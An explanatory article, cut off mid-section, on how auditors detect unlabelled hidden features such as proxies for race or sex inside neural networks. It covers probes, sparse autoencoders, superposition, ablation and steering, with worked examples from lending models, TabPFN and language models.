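# Unlabelled features in the hidden layers of deployed models: how auditors find them and decide whether they matter

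## What an unlabelled hidden feature is

An unlabelled hidden feature is a property that a neural network represents in its intermediate calculations but that nobody has yet identified. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of small calculations, with settings learned from data. Lenders use small networks to score loan applications, and chat assistants run on very large ones. Between input and output, a network computes many quantities that no designer chose or named. Some track things a person would recognise, such as whether a product review is favourable. Some track race, sex, age or another protected attribute, meaning a trait on which the law restricts decisions.

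### Hidden layers and training

A lender might use a neural network to predict who will repay. The network's input layer is a list of numbers about the applicant: income, debts, years in the current job. Its output layer is a single number, the predicted chance of default. The layers in between are hidden layers, made up of hidden nodes, or neurons. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the "bias", which here has nothing to do with unfairness) and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the node's activation. A layer's activations for one applicant form a list, usually written h, which is the next layer's only input.

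Engineers decide how many layers and nodes a network has, and training sets the weights. Training starts from random weights, runs past applications through the network, compares the predictions with what happened, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the predictions are good. Ordinary training measures only the error at the output, so a hidden node may end up computing anything that helps to reduce it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers were studying what networks learn long before today's models. One of the survey's early examples is a 1986 paper in which Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network's nodes can come to encode interpretable features of the concepts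 it represents.

The best-known case is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 4,096 nodes on 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text, which is roughly the next character, and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a simple classifier to the activations to sort reviews into positive and negative, and noticed that one node provided nearly all of the classifier's predictive power. A cut-off on that node alone sorted 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 nodes together.

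They also held the node at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. At +1 it produced praise, and at −1 it produced mostly complaints, with an occasional favourable sentence. This showed that the node affected the network's output and didn't just correlate with sentiment. The node probably formed because pleased and angry customers write different words, so a running estimate of which one is writing makes the next character easier to predict. This case is unusually simple, though, because the network represented one property in one node.

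### How a deleted attribute comes back

The same process can produce a feature for race as well as for sentiment. Suppose the lender deletes race from its data but keeps postcode and employment history. Both are proxies, meaning permitted inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call such cases "redundant encodings" because the other data already contain information about group membership.

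In the United States the reasons are historical. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, a study of fair-lending law, notes that geographical lines matched racial ones so closely for so long that litigants treated them as near equivalents. Work histories also differ by race. Gillis cites a field experiment in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names.

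Two weak proxies can make a strong one. In an invented example, a town has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 70% live in the north and 60% have a gap in their employment, compared with 30% and 20% in group B. Guessing "group A" would be right for 70% of the northerners and 75% of the people with a gap. If the two traits are independent within each group, 210 people in group A have both (0.7 × 0.6 × 500), as do 30 in group B (0.3 × 0.2 × 500). Guessing "group A" for these 240 people would be right 87.5% of the time.

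A single hidden node with weights of 1 on "lives in the north" and "has a gap" and a bias of −1 can pick these people out. After the ReLU, its activation is 1 for applicants with both traits and 0 for everybody else. It is active for 42% of group A and 6% of group B. Training tends to produce something like this node if people with both traits default more often than either trait alone would suggest. The node would be just as useful to the network if race made no difference to repayment among people with the same postcode and work history, and it would still be active much more often for group A.

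Real lenders use many more than two inputs, so Gillis concludes that an algorithm can recover a protected characteristic better than classic proxies such as zip codes allow, and that formally excluding race does not rule out its consideration. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found something similar in language models asked to price loans. When it replaced the mention of race in the prompt with the name of the applicant's university, the name activated the same layers that had responded to race when the prompt stated it.

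### Why a feature need not sit in one node

Features often share nodes, which is less convenient for auditors than a feature having a node almost to itself, as sentiment did. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed why, using very small networks trained on artificial data. Each network had to compress a list of features into a hidden layer with fewer nodes than features, and then recover the list.

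Say the layer has two nodes and there are three features: the applicant is self-employed, moved house recently, or is divorced. (Marital status is a protected attribute in US credit law.) Two nodes make a plane, and any pair of activations is a point on it. The network can give each feature its own direction in that plane, a fixed weighting of the two nodes. When the three features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement spaces the directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, so that their tips form an equilateral triangle:

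- self-employed: (1, 0)
- moved recently: (−0.5, 0.87)
- divorced: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation h is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. This layer has no ReLU, so h can have negative entries. To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies h by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| Features present | Node 1 | Node 2 | Read-out: self-employed | Read-out: moved | Read-out: divorced |
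|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Moved | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Divorced | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-employed and moved | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature present, the read-out is perfect because the ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two. With two present, each is read out at half strength. With all three, they cancel and the information is lost. The method therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Elhage and colleagues call the method superposition. They trained two-node networks on five features. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

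The two columns of node values are awkward for an audit because no single node stands for divorce. Node 1 takes the same value for a divorced applicant as for one who has just moved, so an auditor who checked the layer node by node could miss the attribute altogether. Deleting node 2 would not cleanly remove "divorced" either, because it would damage "moved" just as badly and leave a trace of "divorced" in node 1.

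How far this carries over to deployed models is less certain. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, ran the same kind of toy model with 10,000 features. The layers always held more features than they had nodes, but narrow layers left many features out entirely, and when some features were more common than others, the rare ones were more likely to be left out. If real networks behave the same way, a small model may not represent an uncommon trait at all. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they list properties that networks encode in shapes more complicated than a straight direction. Directions are still a good working assumption for many properties. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studies sentiment as a direction in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Researchers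 still dispute how often single nodes can be interpreted.

### Probes

If the auditor already knows which attribute to look for, the standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version. It computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all the nodes in the layer, and turns the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The auditor runs applicants whose race is on record through the lender's model, stores h for each of them, and fits w and b so that p comes out near 1 for members of the group and near 0 for everybody else. The lender's model stays as it was. The test is how well the probe does on applicants it was not fitted to. In the triangle above, w = (−0.5, −0.87) and b = −0.5 give a divorced applicant a score of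 0.5 and the other two a score of −1. The probe has found the direction that no single node revealed.

Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, proposed this check for lenders that have removed race and gender from their data, but goes too far in arguing that the model has learned to discriminate by proxy if the probe does well. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, lists its correlational nature among the standing criticisms, and Barez and colleagues recommend probes for finding sensitive information in a model but not for claiming that the model uses it. In the imaginary town, a probe would succeed on any layer that passes along postcode and employment history, regardless of how they affected the output. A failed probe also proves little, because the attribute may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

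A probe's score should also be compared with a baseline. In Allen's own chess experiments, a network chose which piece to move, and a linear probe predicted from its activations whether White was ahead in material. The probe was right 77% of the time, but White was ahead on 76% of the boards, so always predicting "yes" would have been right about as often. Allen also found single nodes that matched the full probe's F1 score of 0.86 (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms), and took this as evidence that those nodes carried the property, but always predicting "yes" would also have scored 0.86.

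### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for, and it needs applicants whose attribute is known. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs neither. It is a second network, trained on the first one's activations, that rewrites each h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, an encoder turns h into a longer list z, and a decoder rebuilds h from z:

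z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. Each position in z is a latent, a candidate feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training makes the following quantity as small as it can, on average over a great many activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ pushes more entries to zero. The decoder's columns have to keep a fixed length or be counted in the penalty, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate. For the two-node layer above, an ideal SAE would have three latents, one for each corner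 of the triangle, and only one would be active for a self-employed applicant who had neither moved nor divorced.

The two terms conflict even in that ideal case. If the right latent takes the value a, the error is (1 − a)² and the penalty is λa, so the sum is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the SAE assigns a strength of 0.9 to a feature whose true strength is 1. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of z. With either version, a good score on the trade-off does not guarantee the right features. In the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAEs whose latents mixed several features rebuilt the activations more accurately than the correct SAE did.

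Templeton and colleagues ran the method at scale on a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. A latent has no name until a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writes a description, called the feature label. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody had listed, though simpler methods are better at detecting a concept the researcher can already name. One use they propose is searching for unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs.

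### What an auditor has to decide

Suppose an auditor of the lender in the imaginary town finds the node that is active for 42% of group A and 6% of group B. "Lives in the north and has an employment gap" is an accurate label for it, and "probably belongs to group A" is also a reasonable one. The auditor's choice between them will influence the rest of the audit.

Finding out whether the model uses the feature takes an intervention. In ablation, the auditor sets the node to zero, or to its average, and measures how the predictions change. In steering, the auditor raises or lowers it while the model runs, as Radford and colleagues did with the sentiment neuron. If the predictions don't change, the model may not use the node, or another part of the network may be carrying the same information.

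Finally, the lender has to decide what to do about the node, and measurement alone does not settle that. It can remove the node by retraining the model without the inputs that feed it, or by concept erasure, which edits the activations so that group membership can no longer be read from them. It can document what the node tracks and how strongly it moves the predictions, then check the node again as the pool of applicants changes. Or it can keep the node as it is, on the grounds that postcode and employment history predict repayment for reasons unrelated to race.

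## Finding hidden features in tabular models

The imaginary lender's network is a tabular model, which reads one row of data per applicant, with columns for income, debts and so on. Many tabular networks are small enough for an auditor to check every hidden node. The auditor records the nodes' activations for a sample of applicants, compares them across groups, and then trains a second model to predict the attribute the lender removed from the inputs.

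### Comparing activations across groups

The sample should consist of applicants whom the lender left out of the training data, and the auditor needs to know each applicant's group. This information can be hard to get because the law often limits what lenders may collect about race. Running the sample through the network produces a table with one row per applicant and one column per hidden node. The auditor then adds a column for the applicant's group, which the network never receives as input.

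The simplest method compares a node's average activation in group A with its average in group B, but this can miss nodes that distinguish the groups. Suppose a node's activation is 0.5 for everybody in group B, while in group A it is 0 for half the applicants and 1 for the rest. The averages are equal, yet the node separates the groups perfectly. A plot of the two distributions would show this, as would mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the group.

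The raw difference between the groups' averages also depends on a node's scale. In a ReLU network, multiplying a node's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes this difference ten times larger without changing any prediction. Auditors can correct for scale by dividing each difference by the node's standard deviation before ranking the nodes.

Chance differences are another problem in networks with many nodes. The chess network in Allen's experiments had 384 hidden nodes, in three layers of 128. At the usual 5% significance level, about 19 of them would appear to differ between two groups even if group membership had nothing to do with the activations. One remedy is to shuffle the group column many times and record the largest difference in the network after each shuffle. The auditor then keeps only the nodes whose real difference is larger than nearly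 all of those recorded differences.

An older approach looks for nodes connected with biased decisions. *NeuronFair* (2021) defines individual discrimination as different predictions for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive attribute, and it looks for activation patterns that accompany such decisions. This test works only if the attribute is one of the model's inputs. If a lender has removed race from the data, two applicants who differ only in race have identical inputs and get the same prediction.

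### The observer model

Allen calls a model trained on another model's activations an observer model, and the other model an object model. A linear probe is a simple observer. In Allen's loan example, the lender has removed gender and race from the inputs but still has them in the original data. The auditor uses them as labels to train the observer to predict them from the activations. Allen proposed this application but did not test it, and all the experiments were on chess.

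Allen also defines a set of nodes as "denoting" a property, at a threshold t, if some observer that reads only those nodes performs better than t. To use this definition, an auditor has to choose the nodes and the type of observer, and both choices affect the answer.

Allen found the single nodes that did as well as the full chess probe by looking at the linear observer's weights, which were much larger for two nodes than for the rest. Two non-linear observers were right about White's lead in material 81% of the time, compared with 77% for the linear one, so the activations held some information that a linear observer could not extract.

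Accuracy is a poor measure for rare groups. White was in check on 4.7% of the boards, so always answering "no" would be 95% accurate. The linear observer for check was also 95% accurate, but its F1 score was 0.09. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracies for each group, so always giving the same answer scores 50% when there are two groups.

In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sensitive attribute could be read from the last hidden layer of ordinary networks. On Adult, a set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, a linear probe recovered the attribute with 71.7% balanced accuracy and a small neural network with 79.1%, against 50% for guessing. On COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset on which they used four groups, the figures were 45.1% and 48.5%, against 25%. The attribute was readable on both datasets,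 but the networks may not have rebuilt it from proxies, because a network that receives an attribute as an input can pass it along.

An auditor should also train an observer on the raw inputs. A hidden layer computed only from those inputs cannot contain more information about race than they do, although it may make that information easier to read. If the observer predicts race as well from the raw inputs as from the hidden layer, its success is mostly evidence about the applicants' data rather than about what the network learned.

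### From separating the groups to changing the score

A node can separate the groups well and still have little effect on their scores. The last hidden layer is the easiest place to check this. Suppose the lender's network has three nodes there, and a higher score means a higher predicted risk of default:

score = c + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

Here c is a constant, and each w is the weight on a node's activation h. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a group's average score is c plus each weight times the group's average activation. Subtracting group B's average score from group A's cancels c:

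gap = w₁(mean of h₁ in A − mean of h₁ in B) + the same term for nodes 2 and 3

| Node | Mean in A | Mean in B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.5 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | | 0.26 |

If each node is either 0 (off) or 1 (on) and the groups are the same size, guessing "group A" when node 1 is on and "group B" when it is off would be right 80% of the time. The same rule would be right 55% of the time with node 2 and 50% with node 3. An auditor who ranked the nodes by how well they predict the group would therefore put node 1 first by a wide margin, even though node 1 accounts for 0.06 of the 0.26 gap, or 23%, and node 2 accounts for the other 77%.

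Ablation leads to the same conclusion in this layer. If the auditor fixes node 1 at its average for everybody, the gap between the two groups' average scores falls from 0.26 to 0.20. Fixing node 2 instead cuts it to 0.06. Node 3 raises an applicant's score by 1.5 when it is on, but it does not affect the gap.

Contributions can also be negative. If a fourth node contributed −0.26, the groups would have the same average score even though several nodes still separated them. If the lender's network converts the score into a probability with a curve, as most networks of this kind do, the contributions account exactly for the gap in scores but only roughly for the gap in probabilities.

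The lender cannot tell from the sum whether the gap reflects real credit risk, because the arithmetic is the same either way. Node 2 might track how much of their credit limit people use. If heavy users default more often in both groups, and group A has more of them, some of the 0.20 reflects a real difference in risk. Node 2 might instead track a postcode that doesn't help predict repayment once the lender knows a person's income and debts. To distinguish these cases, the lender needs repayment records to check whether people in the two groups with the same score default at the same rate, and it has those records only for people it lent money to.

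The sum also does not explain why node 2 differs between the groups. A node in an earlier layer might track race closely and feed into node 2, but the auditor cannot simply repeat the calculation there, because the ReLU functions in between stop the contributions from adding up to the total difference. For example, the node from the imaginary town is active only when both traits are present, and its average is 0.42 in group A and 0.06 in group B. Setting either "lives in the north" or "has a gap" to zero for everybody switches the node off and removes the whole difference of 0.36. Each input therefore seems to account for 100% of the difference, giving a total of 200%.

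### XNNTab: features with automatic names

The three-node calculation tells the lender that node 2 matters most, but not what node 2 is. The credit-scoring company FICO deals with this by constraining its networks so that each hidden node has only a few inputs. XNNTab leaves the hidden layers unconstrained and adds a sparse autoencoder (SAE) after the last one. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, build the model in four steps:

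1. They train an ordinary network to predict the outcome. Its last hidden layer produces the activation h, and a table of weights W turns h into the prediction.
2. They train an SAE on h. Its latents are z = ReLU(Mh + b), and the rebuilt activation is ĥ = Mᵀz. The encoder and decoder share one table of weights, M, which the decoder uses with its rows and columns swapped.
3. They freeze everything except W and retrain W to predict the outcome from ĥ instead of h.
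4. They multiply W by Mᵀ to get a single table, W′, which connects the latents directly to the output.

Before the final conversion to probabilities, the output is now a weighted sum of latents, so an auditor could apply the three-node calculation to it, using latents in place of nodes. Elhadri and colleagues did not compare groups this way.

They name the latents automatically. For each latent, they collect the training rows that activate it most strongly, then use a program called Skope-rules to search for a short rule about the input columns that picks out those rows. They set its precision to 1 to look for rules that match no rows outside the set. Of the rules it finds, they keep the one with the highest recall, meaning the one that matches the largest share of the set.

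One latent on the Adult data has the rule "gender is Female", age at most 18.5 and at most 24.5 working hours a week. The rule covers only 236 of the 978 rows that strongly activate the latent, a recall of 24%. Labelling the latent "teenage girls in part-time work" could therefore be misleading, since the other 742 rows may include men. Another latent has a similar rule about age and hours that does not mention gender, and it covers 43% of that latent's rows.

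Elhadri and colleagues list a selection of 15 Adult latents, ten of which have rules that include marital status, age or gender. The rules could include these because all three were input columns. If a lender deleted the gender column, a latent might still track gender through occupation and working hours, but its rule could include only those two columns. To catch this, an auditor would have to give the deleted column to the rule-finding program but not to the network.

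Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven public datasets. The table shows macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each outcome. XGBoost is a popular method that combines many decision trees, and logistic regression is a simple linear model.

| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Ordinary network | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 48,842 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
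| Churn (bank customers) | 10,000 | 0.601 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Credit_g (credit risk) | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Spambase (spam email) | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 581,012 | 0.476 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Gesture (hand gestures) | 9,873 | 0.224 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Car (car ratings) | 1,728 | 0.358 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

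They also report plain accuracy on four of the datasets: 85.0% on Adult, 86.1% on Churn, 96.8% on Covertype and 66.5% on Gesture. XNNTab roughly matches the ordinary network on every dataset, so adding the SAE reduces performance little or not at all. On Credit_g, the only lending dataset of the seven, XNNTab does no better than logistic regression, which has no hidden layer to audit.

Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab fully interpretable, which is too strong. They acknowledge that Skope-rules cannot find a rule for every latent, and the model still uses the unnamed latents in its predictions. On Credit_g, explaining one prediction can also take a lot of reading, because an average of 19 of the 57 latents are active for each applicant. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), notes that several of the rules on Adult and Churn are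 redundant.

### Inside TabPFN

XNNTab starts from a small network trained on the task at hand. TabPFN is instead a transformer, the type of network behind chat assistants, and its developers trained it in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A lender would give it a table of past loans with their outcomes, plus a new application, and it would predict that loan's outcome in one pass without changing any weights, which is called in-context learning. The activations for an applicant therefore depend on the table of past loans as well as on the application.

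That dependence caused problems for probes in Gupta, Sethi and Kumar's *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026). They generated tables from the formula z = αx + βy, with different values of α and β, and tried to read the coefficients from the activations. When they gave TabPFN each table separately and pooled the activations, the probe failed even on its own training data. When they merged the tables into one, with an extra column marking which coefficients applied, the probe worked well from about the sixth layer. They caution that the probe may have detected which original table a row came from without reading the coefficients. If features for race behave the same way, a lender would need to fit a new probe each time it updates its table of past loans.

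The same study found signs of step-by-step calculation. With the formula z = a·b + c, a linear probe could read the product a·b from the middle layers, but less well from later ones. A probe could read the final answer by layer 5, although TabPFN's own output stage could not decode it until around layer 8. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, similarly found that the early layers of six tabular transformers gave good predictions on real datasets once each layer had its own decoder. An auditor who checks only the last layer of such a model may miss where a feature first appears.

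Other researchers have searched TabPFN node by node. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, score every pairing of a node with a concept, such as a medical diagnosis, on two measures. Saliency is the mutual information between the node's activation and the concept, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the share of the node's total saliency that belongs to that concept:

selectivity = saliency for this concept ÷ sum of the node's saliencies for all concepts

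Suppose a node has a saliency of 0.30 for "female", 0.10 for "works part-time" and 0.10 for "under 25". Its selectivity for "female" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.6. If the auditor adds "works in nursing" to the list of concepts, and the node has a saliency of 0.50 for it, the selectivity for "female" drops to 0.3, even though the node has not changed. Selectivity therefore depends on which concepts the auditor lists, and a short list makes nodes look more specialised than they are.

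Knauer and colleagues applied the measures to emergency-department records from a Boston hospital, using several hundred diagnosis codes as the concepts and four tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care. They shuffled the labels to estimate what chance would produce, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Fewer than 1% of the 4,608 nodes they examined were significantly salient and selective for a concept. The best matches included a node in the first layer for disorders of fluid and salt balance and a node near the end for diseases of the circulatory system. Probes limited to a few nodes missed the most selective pairs, so Knauer and colleagues recommend an exhaustive search.

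The results in *ConceptTracer* are hard to reconcile with those of an earlier search on the same four tasks. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) found that the best node for predicting intensive care matched congenital malformations, and that the best nodes for the other three tasks all matched transport accidents. Only two of the four matches were statistically significant, and no selectivity was above 0.73. Neither concept appears among the best matches in *ConceptTracer*, which used a newer version of TabPFN, a different formula for saliency and a more careful significance test. Which TabPFN nodes are listed as interpretable evidently depends a good deal on the search method.

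Examining components one at a time can also miss information spread across several of them. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) studied TabPFN's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here between columns and between rows. On artificial data, no single head revealed which columns caused which others, but a probe that read all six heads in a layer together partly predicted this, scoring 0.60 to 0.68 where guessing scores 0.5.

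None of these probes and searches shows what TabPFN uses. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by ablating heads in TabPFN-2.5 one at a time on two artificial tasks. The model has three heads of the kind they studied in each of its 18 layers. On the simpler task, y = a·b + c, ablating one head in the first layer had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as large as for any other head. Another head in the first layer concentrated its attention just as narrowly, yet ablating it did almost nothing. On the harder, 50-column task, the head with the largest effect was in the same position within its layer, but in the seventeenth layer.

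They also tried steering, but a direction computed from one set of rows barely changed the predictions for other rows. They attribute this to in-context learning, which they think leaves TabPFN without the fixed directions that make steering work in language models. *ConceptTracer* suggests finding "bias-related neurons" in future work and turning them down by steering. The steering result suggests this may not be possible in TabPFN, though the evidence is weak because they tried only one task.

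The probing study, *ConceptTracer* and the study of attention heads did not test any protected attributes. The hospital records in *ConceptTracer* included demographic columns, but the search covered only diagnoses. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test. It used nanoTabPFN, a small reimplementation of TabPFN, to predict income from Alabama census data, and trained probes to recover gender, race or age from the activations. The model's input did not include that attribute for the person whose income it was predicting.

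Averaged over the three attributes, the probes had an AUC of 0.746. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. Probes on the raw columns reached 0.783. nanoTabPFN had therefore kept most of what the other columns contained about the missing attribute, without making it easier to find. The paper calls these probes linear but names XGBoost, which is not linear, as the probing model, so the result does not show that gender, race or age lies along a single direction.

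## Finding hidden features in transformers

Suppose the imaginary lender replaces its application form with a letter, and a language model reads and scores it. The model is a transformer, like TabPFN, but is far larger and takes text as input. It splits the letter into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. An auditor can no longer line up one row per applicant and go through the nodes in turn. Instead, the auditor can search for one attribute at a time, or collect many candidate features and label them afterwards.

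### Why auditors can't check every node

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and represents each token with 4,096 numbers after each layer, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). Processing a 1,000-token letter therefore produces about 147 million numbers. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it receives and passes on the total, which researchers call the residual stream.

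Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model, has more than 18,000 hidden nodes in each of its 28 layers, or over half a million altogether. If an auditor tested every node for a difference between two groups at the 5% significance level, about 25,000 nodes would appear to differ by chance, compared with 19 in the chess network.

Single nodes are also hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random nodes and 50 random SAE latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the nodes typically responded to several unrelated subjects. Most of the latents they checked were not just copies of nodes, since 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any node in any earlier layer.

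Text often implies an attribute without stating it. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, give examples from hospital notes. "Pt is 42 yo AA female" states the patient's race, while "Pt required a Spanish interpreter" only suggests an ethnicity. A search for racial terms would miss the second. The auditor also doesn't know in advance which token's activation will encode the inference. It could be "Spanish", "interpreter" or a full stop several sentences later.

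### Searching for a named attribute

An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model tracks sex can start with two sets of letters, one from women and one from men. The auditor runs both sets through the model and stores the activations at one layer. Each letter has hundreds of activations, one per token, and the auditor has to pool them into a single list per letter before comparing the groups.

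How a latent's values are pooled across a letter affects what the search can find. Suppose one latent has the value 8 on one token of a 400-token letter and 0 everywhere else, while another has the value 0.5 on every token. Their averages are 0.02 and 0.5, so averaging nearly hides the first latent. Their maximums are 8 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Their sums are 8 and 200, and sums also grow with the length of the letter. If women wrote longer letters than men, many latents would have higher sums for women even if both groups wrote about the same things in the same way.

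After pooling, the simplest comparison is a difference of means:

d = (mean of h over women's letters) − (mean of h over men's letters)

This gives a direction, d, in the layer. The auditor can use d in place of a probe's weights to score a new letter. The same subtraction works on SAE latents. *Qwen-Scope* calls this the contrastive method, which averages each latent over each set of texts and then ranks the latents by the difference between the averages. The advantage of using latents is that they may already have labels, whereas d is only a list of numbers.

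The auditor can then fit a sparse probe, a classifier that uses only the few latents with the largest differences. The probe shows how well these latents together predict the group and gives each one a weight.

Whether SAE latents make better probes than ordinary activations depends on how they are compared. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, summed each latent over all the tokens of a text, recorded whether the total was above 1, and trained a classifier on these binary values. On tasks such as detecting toxic text, the classifier reached macro F1 scores above 0.8 and did better than a probe on the model's ordinary activations. However, that probe received only the last token's activation, while the SAE classifier used information from every token. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders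 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, cite another comparison in which the SAE's apparent advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also pool over tokens.

Both kinds of search can pick up the wrong difference. If many of the women in the sample are nurses and many of the men are engineers, the largest differences may be in latents for nursing and engineering. Templeton and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched with single prompts, because the most active latents often reflected punctuation or syntax. They got better results by keeping the latents that were active on every prompt in a set and inactive on a set of "negative" prompts. Here, the auditor could add letters from male nurses and female engineers.

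### Nodes that track race and ethnicity

Hu and colleagues used probes to search for individual nodes in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their first dataset, ToxiGen, contains machine-written toxic statements about minority groups, which they sorted into five categories. The second, C-REACT, contains 17,281 sentences from real hospital notes, annotated to show whether they state the patient's race directly or imply it through language or country of origin.

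They first averaged the final layer's activations over all the tokens in a text, then fitted a linear probe to predict the group from the average. On ToxiGen the probes were right about 75% of the time. For each group, the probe has one list of weights, w, which is a direction in the residual stream.

The next step was to find nodes that push the residual stream in that direction. Whenever a node is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, v, multiplied by its activation. Hu and colleagues compared v with w using cosine similarity:

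cosine = (w·v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)

This score is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They ranked all the nodes in the last four layers by this score and took the top 20. Even a meaningless direction has a top 20, so they also checked each node with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to v and lists the words that the node makes more likely. They kept a node only if its words clearly matched the group.

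| Model | Group | Source of the probe | Words the node makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Asian | ToxiGen | Li, yuan, Dong, Huang, Wang |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Black | ToxiGen | Jamaica, Caribbean, Trinidad, Jazz |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Native American | ToxiGen | colonial, colon, colony, imperial |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Black | Hospital notes, direct | racist, racism, Harlem, segregation |
| Mistral-7B | White | Hospital notes, indirect | Russian, Vlad, Moscow, Soviet |

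The models had many nodes for surnames, places, religions and historical associations, some of them offensive, rather than one node for race. Most of these nodes were more active on text about their own group than on text about others, though the pattern was weaker for the Asian and Native American nodes.

The Russian words associated with White patients show how much the result depends on the texts. Russian was the language most often recorded for White patients in the notes with indirect mentions, so "Russian speaker" describes that direction better than "White". A probe trained on notes from a hospital elsewhere might have found something else.

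The word filter also limits the search because it selects only nodes that make group-related words more likely. This suits a model that writes text, but a node in the lender's model could respond to an applicant's background and lower the score without making any such word more likely. The method would discard that node. It would also miss any node before the last four layers.

Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect mentions alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The Asian nodes from the indirect probe were more active on these notes than those from the direct probe, yet changing the nodes from the direct probe corrected more of the errors. A node's activity therefore doesn't show how much it influences the answer.

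### Searching without an attribute in mind

An auditor can search for features without choosing an attribute first by training an SAE on activations from a large amount of ordinary text. A language model then reads the passages that activate each latent most strongly and writes a feature label describing what they have in common.

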